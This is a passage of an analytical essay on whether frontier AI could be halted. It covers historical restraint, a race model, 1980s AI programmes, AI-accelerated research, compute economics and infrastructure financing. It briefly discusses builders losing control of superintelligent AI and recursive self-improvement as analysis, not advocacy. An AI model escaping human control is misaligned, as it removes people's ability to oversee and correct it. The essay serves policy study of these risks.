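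He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that armies built and rarely hear about the ones they didn't. When people do hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. He is right that this can hide real cases of restraint. But the list accepts almost any reason for stopping, so it overcounts restraint by including ordinary failures, such as the nuclear bomber, alongside deliberate refusals.

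AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others, which excludes projects that simply cost too much. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones to study, so their cases can show that restraint happens but not how often. Nobody has made a comparable list of the temptations people gave in to.

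The finished studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts thinks it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research into it. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

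The geoengineering taboo also shows how much can depend on a few people. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness in its cases. The benefits to society would have been enormous, but it's unclear how much any one company or government could have kept. An oil company that cooled the planet, for example, could not have charged everyone who benefited. If nobody could have collected the trillions, these cases aren't examples of anyone turning down that much money.

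### Would AI be worth more to the winner?

AI companies can charge for what their models do, so the temptation to carry on when a rival stops is easier to see. The military version of this objection goes further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over the work of AI research, after which even a small lead would keep growing because the leader would improve faster than anyone else could. They expect the leader to then use its AI to invent and mass-produce weapons until it can disarm its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces, at little risk to itself.

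If that is right, the history in this section offers little comfort, because coming second in building superintelligent AI would mean permanent defeat. No country with a supersonic airliner could stop another from building one later, and coming second with a collider would only be a nuisance.

Maas concedes that AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. The nuclear bomber had no profitable use during its development, and a few officials could shut it down, whereas AI earns money at every stage and has many owners.

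One reply is that people have made similar claims before. States that gave up nuclear weapons programmes gave up the most powerful weapon in existence, although many could rely on an ally that had it. A stronger reply is that the dominance doctrine assumes whoever builds superintelligent AI will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues describe a rival camp that expects equally fast progress but thinks the builders will lose control, with catastrophic results for everyone.

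Even a modest risk of that kind changes the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values winning at +10, a rival's victory at −10, a loss of control by anyone at −100, and a world in which both sides stop at 0. Suppose also that a country racing alone has a 90 percent chance of keeping control. If its rival has stopped, racing is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1,

which is worse than stopping too. If the rival is racing and the country stops, it can expect

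0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19.

If both race and are equally likely to win, the gains and losses from victory cancel out, leaving only the risk of losing control, which comes to −10 at the same 10 percent risk. So on these numbers, each country should do whatever the other does, whether that is racing or stopping. Stopping alone would be better only if competition made both sides so careless that the risk rose above 19 percent.

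If there were no risk of losing control of AI, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The disagreement about AI is therefore partly about how large that risk is, and partly about whether each side can tell what the other is doing. The United States and the Soviet Union both misread a test aircraft as a step towards a working bomber. A rival can also miss a real weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, and the West took years to find out.

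Inspectors might find AI harder to monitor than either. AI Impacts notes that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but that a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine.

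## Could AI progress disappoint, as earlier AI programmes did?

A programme can also end because the technology doesn't do what its backers hoped, as happened with the nuclear-powered bomber. Earlier AI programmes also disappointed governments. In the early 1980s Japan and the United States each began a ten-year programme to build machines that could reason, and neither country got the machines it wanted.

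### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Engineers at the time sorted computers into four generations, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. The fifth would use many processors together to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The ministry hoped the project would let Japan lead an industry in which it had followed the United States and Britain.

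The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer answers questions by trying to prove statements from them. A typical workstation made about 100,000 logical inferences per second, and the project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion. The plan allowed three years for basic research, four for building the parts and three for a complete prototype.

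Americans took the plan seriously. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck described it as a challenge to American leadership in computing. They repeated the race argument, even though nobody yet knew how to build the machine. They expected knowledge to become the main source of national wealth, and they wanted a national effort comparable to the space shuttle so that Japan would not control it.

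The rival project, Japan's Fifth Generation, was also much smaller than the alarm about it suggested. Japan spent a little less than ¥57 billion on it, or about $320 million, over its whole life. IBM spent about ¥370 billion on research and development in 1982 alone, more than six times as much. The Fifth Generation was also below the billion-dollar threshold usually used to define a megaproject.

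Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built five working parallel machines, along with a database system, a program for legal reasoning and another for proving theorems. But they never found a good way to combine logic programming with many processors. In the languages they chose, the computer had to commit to one line of reasoning and drop the alternatives, which removed much of what had made logic programming attractive. Ordinary processors also improved so quickly that commercial workstations were soon faster than the project's special hardware.

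The Fifth Generation project ran its full term and was not cancelled. The main project ended in 1992 and follow-up work ended in 1994, without a commercial success, because companies had no reason to buy what it had produced. A government committee judged that it had made major contributions to computing, though the committee had a strong interest in justifying the spending.

### The American response

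Japan's announcement prompted spending in several other countries. Britain sent a delegation in October 1981 to discuss working with the Japanese, then started its own programme, Alvey, which ran from 1984 to 1990. American companies formed a research consortium, and European governments funded another programme.

The largest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Department spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. It covered everything from chip manufacturing to AI software. The department's research agency, DARPA, also promised three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Planners expected work on these systems to show researchers which advances they needed, and they set deadlines for those advances.

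In 1985 the self-driving vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at 3 kilometres an hour, and by 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour. But it handled shadows and changes in the light poorly, and it was far from the scout the army wanted, which had to find its own way across open country.

By the late 1980s the initiative was clearly going to fall short of machine intelligence. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over the DARPA office that ran it. He thought AI was not the next important wave in computing and cut AI funding deeply, but work on faster computers continued. The initiative lost its AI goals several years before it ended, without a public vote like those that stopped the airliner and the collider.

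Both governments had set a timetable for discoveries that no one knew how to make, and a larger budget couldn't fix that. Their programmes also relied heavily on knowledge that people wrote down as rules, whereas today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of data. Cheap general-purpose hardware, which had made the Fifth Generation's machines pointless, later helped make this kind of learning practical. The programmes' failure delayed machine intelligence by decades and shifted research to a different method, but didn't end the search.

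### What AI can already do

Backers of AI in the 1980s were paying for abilities that no machine had, whereas today's investors can test the product. Some recent results would have seemed absurd even two years ago.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

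The model attempted problems that professional mathematicians had left unsolved and fully solved about 6 percent of them.

The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

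These results make it much less likely that AI will disappoint by failing to do the difficult thing its makers promised. They are weaker evidence about how useful AI will be outside mathematics. Mathematics is unusually convenient for training and testing a model because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expected their ideas to lead to some. He adds in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people who dwell on the lack of direct uses misunderstand how mathematics helps the rest of science.

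AI could still disappoint if progress slowed, or if customers paid too little for what the models do. Future progress depends heavily on whether AI can take over improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Over the past year, many evaluations have found that AI agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies where success is harder to check. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both answers. The agents could run experiments well enough but had more trouble with the parts of research where no test shows whether the work is good.

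The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Its estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models.

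Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic has a financial reason to appear to be accelerating. But it has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

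Other changes may explain part of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computers for experiments. If Anthropic did this in proportion to the productivity gain, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up.

These findings could all be true. AI may double the speed of work with clear answers, do little to help researchers choose what to study, and help one company more than another. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, including monitoring training runs and maintaining large computer clusters, because existing benchmarks cover only some of them. Its ratings of how far AI has automated each task are still subjective. Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch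 AI, warn that the debate about runaway progress relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want researchers to run experiments to settle it.

AI progress shows little sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to models trained to reason through problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

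### If computation stopped growing

AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computation and partly because better methods get more out of each unit of computation (algorithmic efficiency). Multiplying the amount of computation by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, a rough measure of how much computation an older method would need to train an equally capable model.

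Suppose the computation used for training grows by a factor c each year and efficiency grows by a factor a. After t years, effective compute has grown by (c × a)ᵗ, so a thousandfold increase takes

t = log 1000 ÷ log (c × a).

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If computation also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and increases a thousandfold in 2.2 years. If computation stops growing but efficiency continues to grow at the same rate, the same increase takes 3.9 years. The table shows the times for other growth rates.

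| Growth in computation per year | Efficiency grows sixfold | Efficiency grows threefold | Efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 2.2 years | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Twofold | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 5.0 years |
| None | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 10.0 years |

If the sixfold figure is right, halting all growth in computation would delay a thousandfold gain by less than two years. If the halt also slowed efficiency growth to a doubling each year, the delay would be almost eight years.

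The fourfold rate for computation is an assumption, and it may be too high for some companies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If outsiders overestimated the computation behind the newest models, they probably underestimated the gains in efficiency.

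A small experiment gives a much lower figure for efficiency gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. If computation stayed flat, a thousandfold increase at that rate would take about 11 years.

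Part of the difference may come from the size of the training runs. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. They also left out reinforcement learning and anything companies keep secret. Many improvements work better in larger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If computation stopped growing, researchers would lose the extra gains from moving to larger runs. Davidson expects this to matter little, because he guesses that companies compare each method with one only a few months old, when training runs were not much smaller. He asks companies to publish data that would test this guess.

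### Better methods need computation too

The 3.9-year figure depends on researchers continuing to find improvements at the same rate with a fixed supply of computers. They probably wouldn't without more help from AI, because they need computers to test their ideas and they tend to find the easier ideas first. Companies have kept up the pace partly by hiring more people and giving them more computers every year.

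Tadepalli uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research computation⁰·⁴⁵.

If a company cut its research computation by half and changed nothing else, progress would slow by about 27 percent. Efficiency that had been growing sixfold a year would grow 3.7-fold. After a 90 percent cut it would grow 1.9-fold, and if training computation also stayed flat, a thousandfold increase would take about 11 years instead of 3.9. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has tested the formula against cuts that large. But they show why Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that limit research computation, which a limit on the size of single training runs would not cover.

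More productive researchers could make up some of the loss. By the same formula, they would need to get 1.8 times as much done to offset a 50 percent cut, and 6.6 times as much to offset a 90 percent cut. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thinks AI may already be helping on that scale. She reasons that if computation grew no faster than before, efficiency had to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Since experiments also need computers, she estimates that researchers' work must have sped up four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now. Anthropic's staff estimate a speedup of about twelve times.

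Given the figures in the table, that claim needs strong evidence. Doubling the pace of 24-fold annual growth means 576-fold growth (24 × 24) in a year. If computation still grew only fourfold, efficiency would have to rise 144-fold. It is easier to believe that Anthropic started from a slower pace than 24-fold, or that METR's index does not follow effective compute closely. If efficiency did keep growing 144-fold a year, a freeze on computation would barely matter, because efficiency alone would produce a thousandfold increase in effective compute in 1.4 years.

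But AI systems that do research also need chips. A company with a fixed supply would have to divide it among training new models, running experiments, operating the AI that designs them and serving paying customers. It could protect research for a while by turning customers away, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. Kaplan emphasises algorithms but still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

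## Could the money for frontier AI run short?

AI developers spend far more than they earn. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The company can continue this way only while others cover its losses. The supersonic airliner and the collider ended when Congress stopped funding them, but frontier AI has several kinds of backers, who could withdraw for different reasons.

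### Who pays

Large technology companies spend the most on frontier AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft make large profits from advertising, software and online shopping. They are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. CFO Dive reports that Alphabet alone expects capital spending of $195–205 billion in 2026.

These companies have also begun to borrow heavily. *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*, a Chinese-language article by 高 on a Morgan Stanley report, puts the four companies' investment-grade bond sales in 2026 at about $132 billion by the end of September, up roughly 25-fold in a year. Morgan Stanley calculates that the largest technology companies hold more cash than debt, so they can afford the borrowing for now. But the Bank of England puts their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to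 EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors to cover their losses. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, after lowering its target valuation from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

The most fragile group is the neoclouds, specialist companies that borrow to build data centres and rent out the computing power. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had about $52 billion in debt and lease obligations at the end of June.

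### How trouble spreads

A developer signs a contract to rent computing power from a neocloud for several years. The neocloud borrows against the contract, leases a building and orders chips, mostly from Nvidia. If investors stop funding the developer, the neocloud may lose the income it needs to repay its lenders. Those lenders then charge other neoclouds more, and Nvidia sells fewer chips. Nvidia also owns shares in some of its customers, and those shares can lose value too.

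A shortfall could also start with the lenders. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays examples from the Financial Times. Nscale, a British neocloud, has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, which can end the contract if a large project in West Virginia runs late. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned for nearly 500,000. SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls, has contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI. It needs $174 billion to fulfil them and has not yet completed a data centre.

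No single vote can end spending on frontier AI, because the companies, their lenders and their shareholders decide separately. The same was true of American nuclear reactors, but orders still collapsed when slower demand and expensive borrowing hit all the utilities at once. Having many backers protects a technology if one withdraws, but much less if they all face the same problem.

### Gartner's $7 trillion

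On October 14, 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that AI companies might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending by the end of 2030. *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026) gives the main figures. Gartner expects nearly $1 trillion of spending in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, partly because much of what customers pay for AI goes to companies that own few data centres.

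The shortfall doesn't depend on the 12 percent target, since owners would need to recover the $7 trillion even if they wanted no profit. The cut-off date matters more. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects annual spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030, which would be more than a quarter of the total. Chips bought in 2030 will earn most of their revenue later, so a comparison that stops that year makes the investment look worse than it is.

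Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach the 12 percent return before the end of 2032. Companies with other profits could wait that long, but neoclouds probably couldn't. Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Gartner assumes that companies will keep spending as planned, so the gap would shrink if they cut back.

### The debt market and CoreWeave

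Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 and only about $23 billion in September. They issued none in the American investment-grade bond market that month. Morgan Stanley called this a pause. It pointed out that companies had borrowed unusually early in the year, that projects were having trouble with permits and power, and that higher interest rates were forcing some borrowers to renegotiate.

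The bank, which earns fees from arranging such debt, expected borrowing to recover in the fourth quarter. Later figures are consistent with that forecast. Morgan Stanley put the year's borrowing at $466 billion by the end of September, and EconoTimes reports an estimate of $599 billion by late November. If the two estimates count the same kinds of debt, companies borrowed about $133 billion in two months.

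Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, report that on October 14 the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent and its shares fell about 15.5 percent. They could not identify a clear cause, but unexpectedly high inflation figures had pushed up interest rates that morning. CoreWeave issued some of the bonds in June at 9.625 percent and still pays that rate on them, but the higher yield shows roughly what investors would demand for a similar new loan.

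Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argues that even the old rate was too high. He estimates that CoreWeave borrows at about 9 percent but could earn at most 5 percent on what it builds (quoted in 鲍, *CoreWeave股价暴跌15%债券入困境，马斯克惊呼“吓人”，CEO称订单储备强劲*). At those rates, every $1 billion it borrows costs $90 million a year and earns at most $50 million, so growing faster increases the loss.

CoreWeave replied that it had $104.2 billion in orders, enough to cover its debts. But it has to spend more on chips and buildings before it can collect much of that money. The Financial Times also quoted CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee as saying that the company would have strongly positive cash flow if it stopped building. That may be true for a few years, but eventually it would need new chips.

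Investors can insure a bond against default, and the price of that insurance gives a rough estimate of the risk. For CoreWeave it reached about 8.81 percent of the insured amount per year, according to 龙, in *CoreWeave暴跌15%，AI算力生意遭遇融资考验*. If a default would cost lenders 60 percent of their money, a common assumption, the yearly chance of default is

0.0881 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.147,

and the chance over five years is

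1 − (1 − 0.147)⁵ ≈ 0.55.

This probably overstates the danger, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 27 percent.

CoreWeave's results on November 10 calmed investors somewhat. Revenue grew 168 percent in a year to $3.66 billion, though the quarterly loss widened to $709 million. CoreWeave expects most of its capital for 2027 to come from customers who pay in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). This would reduce its need for expensive loans but make its customers and suppliers more vulnerable if the company failed.

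### Delayed or cancelled?

RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large American data-centre projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or officials refused, in 2026. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) cites this figure but describes all 47 projects as cancelled and says they had "fallen through". A delayed project may still open, so the count does not show how many projects developers abandoned.

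Other estimates measure different things. Parekh reports Bernstein's estimate, *Data centers* (The Week, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's, and *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reports UBS's. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives. Of the four, only Ives separates delays from cancellations.

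| Who | Estimate for the United States | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| RegLayer | At least 47 large projects in 2026 | Delays, withdrawals and refusals together |
| Bernstein | About 35% of planned projects | Projects it considers credible |
| Goldman Sachs | 50% of planned capacity | Capacity likely to open in the near term |
| UBS | About 30% of capacity due in 2028 | Capacity at risk if officials pause construction |
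| Dan Ives | At least 10% of 800–1,000 planned AI centres | Cancellations |
| Dan Ives | Up to 20% of the same centres | Longer waits for approval |

Developers can propose several sites for one data centre, and some have neither the money nor the electricity to build anything. Bernstein's figure therefore doesn't mean that developers will cancel 65 percent of what they would otherwise have built.

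Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is hard to classify because it is in trouble but has not been cancelled. After state regulators blocked a gas pipeline that would have served the site, Oracle sent a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events outside its control keep it from meeting a contract. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reports that the project's loan of about $18 billion was already trading in September at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Oracle says it still intends to open the site on schedule, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026).

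Delays can still cause financial damage. A company that has bought chips but has no powered building to put them in earns nothing from them while they lose value.

### The market fall of November 2026

On November 5, two days after the American midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.52 percent and lost about $2.5 trillion in value. An index of chipmakers fell 12.3 percent. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* attributes the fall mainly to fears that the winning Democrats would restrict data centres, particularly in Texas, where the governor-elect had promised to pause construction. President Trump also blamed the Democrats.

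MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call this a rewriting of history. They point out that AI shares were falling before the vote and blame doubts about revenue, citing Gartner's estimate and CoreWeave's losses. They date CoreWeave's fall slightly too late. It came on the same day as Gartner's estimate, not in the week after, and investors had started selling the company's bonds the day before.

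They are right that the decline began before the vote. Technology shares peaked on October 6. CoreWeave lost at least half its value between then and November 5, but only about 18 percent in the two days after the vote.

But the election does seem to have set off the sharpest fall. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the wider market rose on November 4, while Vistra, which sells electricity, fell 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 13 percent. Shares in some of the biggest technology companies rose that day, apparently because investors thought restrictions would save those companies money. Investors seem to have treated the vote as news about construction, and the companies already struggling to borrow were hit hardest.

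The market recovered most of its losses within a week, fell sharply again and then rebounded. The Nasdaq lost 3.8 percent over November as a whole, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). AI shares were falling again by December 4. Such swings matter to companies that need to sell shares or reassure lenders, but a company that funds construction from its profits can ignore them for longer.

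### Growing sales

Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). This is strong evidence that companies are still building, but weaker evidence of whether building is profitable, because Nvidia's revenue is its customers' expense. The network-equipment maker Cisco reported 66 percent revenue growth for the quarter that ended in October 2000, but the following spring it wrote off more than $2 billion of surplus inventory.

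Sales of computing power to outside customers are better evidence of demand. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose 82 percent in a year to $24.8 billion, and Alphabet's finance chief said "the demand still outpaces that investment". But some of those customers are AI developers who pay with investors' money, so these sales are an imperfect measure too.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". News outlets widely reported a figure of $70 billion in September, but Axios later explained that this counted sales through partners in full, so the lower number doesn't mean that OpenAI lost $20 billion in sales.

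OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was also almost triple that of a year earlier, so both descriptions could be accurate. Two flat months after such growth might mean little, but if they turned into a flat year, the company would struggle to justify its contracts. For comparison, data-centre owners would need an average of $1.7 trillion a year from 2026 to 2030 to reach Gartner's $8.5 trillion.

### Railways and fibre

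A new network can keep growing even after its investors lose heavily. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and fell by more than half over the next five years. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament authorised during the boom. But Britain's rail network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850.

Railway construction continued after the crash partly because of how companies sold their shares. Investors paid a small deposit and promised the rest in instalments, which the company could demand as work progressed. Spending on railways therefore peaked in 1847, at nearly 7 percent of national income, two years after share prices did. Long leases and signed orders could similarly keep AI construction going, though a developer that runs out of money can't honour its contracts.

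In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many people believed it was doubling every hundred days. Equipment makers lent their customers money to buy more equipment, and lost it when the customers failed. Global Crossing, which had built a network linking several continents, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought control of it for $250 million. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was the largest in American history up to then. Most of the new fibre lay unused at first, but traffic eventually grew enough to use it, and the new owners could charge less because they had paid so little for it.

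The AI boom is larger than the American railroad and internet booms were. Parekh puts peak investment at 2.2 percent of American GDP for railroads, 1.1 percent for the internet and telecoms, and 3.6 percent for AI. A crash could therefore do more economic harm, but the size of the losses doesn't determine whether people keep using what investors paid for.

### Chips that wear out

Railway lines and optical fibre can last decades, but companies usually expect to replace AI chips within about five or six years. A data centre's building and power connection last much longer, but training a model also requires working chips.

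Chips have short lives, but few would wear out at first if companies stopped buying them, because most of those in use are new. Suppose a company's chip purchases double every year for five years, so that it buys 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units. More than half of its 31 units are then from the last year. If each chip works for five years and the company stops buying, one unit wears out in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The table compares this with a company that had bought the same number of chips every year.

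| Years after purchases stop | Chips left after level purchases | Chips left after purchases that doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 77% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

A sudden stop after a boom would therefore leave most of the computing power in place for about three years, and then it would disappear quickly. Bankruptcy would not destroy the chips any sooner, because a new owner who bought them cheaply would keep running them as long as they earned more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. A crash could make training cheaper for the companies that survived it.

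In the longer run, chips make AI more dependent on investors than railways were. Victorian passengers could use a line for decades after its shareholders had lost their money, but AI users would need someone to invest again within a few years just to keep the same computing power.

### What would end frontier training?

Frontier training doesn't need spending to keep growing. The last section noted that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent. Then a run of that size takes

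10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 28 million chip-hours, and costs about $83 million. That is less than OpenAI takes in on an average day. Staff, experiments and failed attempts add a great deal to the cost of a new model, but the sum is still tiny compared with the trillion dollars a year that companies are spending on infrastructure.

So far, the evidence from autumn 2026 points to a slower build-out. After the election, Ives still expected the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but he thought growth in spending would peak that year rather than in 2028 or 2029. Construction delays, smaller annual increases and takeovers of neoclouds would fit that forecast. They would limit how much larger the next models could be and how many experiments researchers could run, but training would continue.

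If frontier training were ending, developers would stop building better models even with the chips they already had. They would use their research chips to serve customers or rent them out, and would not start new large training runs when capacity became cheap. MacCarthy and Klaus hope for a partial move in this direction. They think existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses, and that a shortage of data centres would weaken the race by making a rival less likely to pull ahead with a better model.

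A shortage could also have the opposite effect. When computing power is scarce, a developer that already has plenty gains a larger advantage from using it for research. Investors have paid high prices for stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they expect better models, so these companies could lose the funding they depend on if they gave up training.

A lack of money alone would end frontier training only if the richest companies stopped too. Alphabet designs its own chips, trains its own models and pays for both largely with money from its other businesses. It could continue even if every neocloud failed, and would have a reason to stop only if its managers or shareholders concluded that a better model would not earn back even the modest cost of training it.

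## Could voters and governments stop or slow frontier AI?

Even a company rich enough to pay for its own models needs permission to build data centres and has to obey the law. On November 3, 2026, American voters rejected data centres in almost every local ballot on them. They also gave control of Congress to the Democrats, many of whom want to regulate AI.

### Who can block what

A local council can refuse permission for a building, but it can't control what a company does with the computers it already owns. Laws on training or releasing models can, but there are few of them so far.

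| Veto point | What it can block | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Local zoning and ballots | One site | Build in another town, or sue |
| State moratoriums | New sites in the state | Build in another state |
| Utility regulators | Cheap or quick grid power | Build a private power plant |
| State AI laws | Releases, and perhaps training | Move, or persuade Congress to override the state |
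| Federal law | Sites, training runs and releases | Move abroad |
| Export controls | Chip sales to other countries | Smuggle chips or rent them elsewhere |
| Treaties | Training in member countries | Train in secret or in a country that refuses to join |

A large training run can use less power than the 50-megawatt threshold in New York's moratorium on new data centres. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the last section took 10¹¹ chip-seconds. A company that spread it over 100 days would need about 11,600 chips. If each chip drew 2 kilowatts, cooling included, the site would use about 23 megawatts, less than half the threshold.

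Experiments and paying customers use far more power than that, so a ban on new sites would still hurt AI companies. But it would mainly limit how fast they can add computing power. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, even a complete freeze on computing power would delay a thousandfold gain in effective compute by less than two years.

### The local ballots

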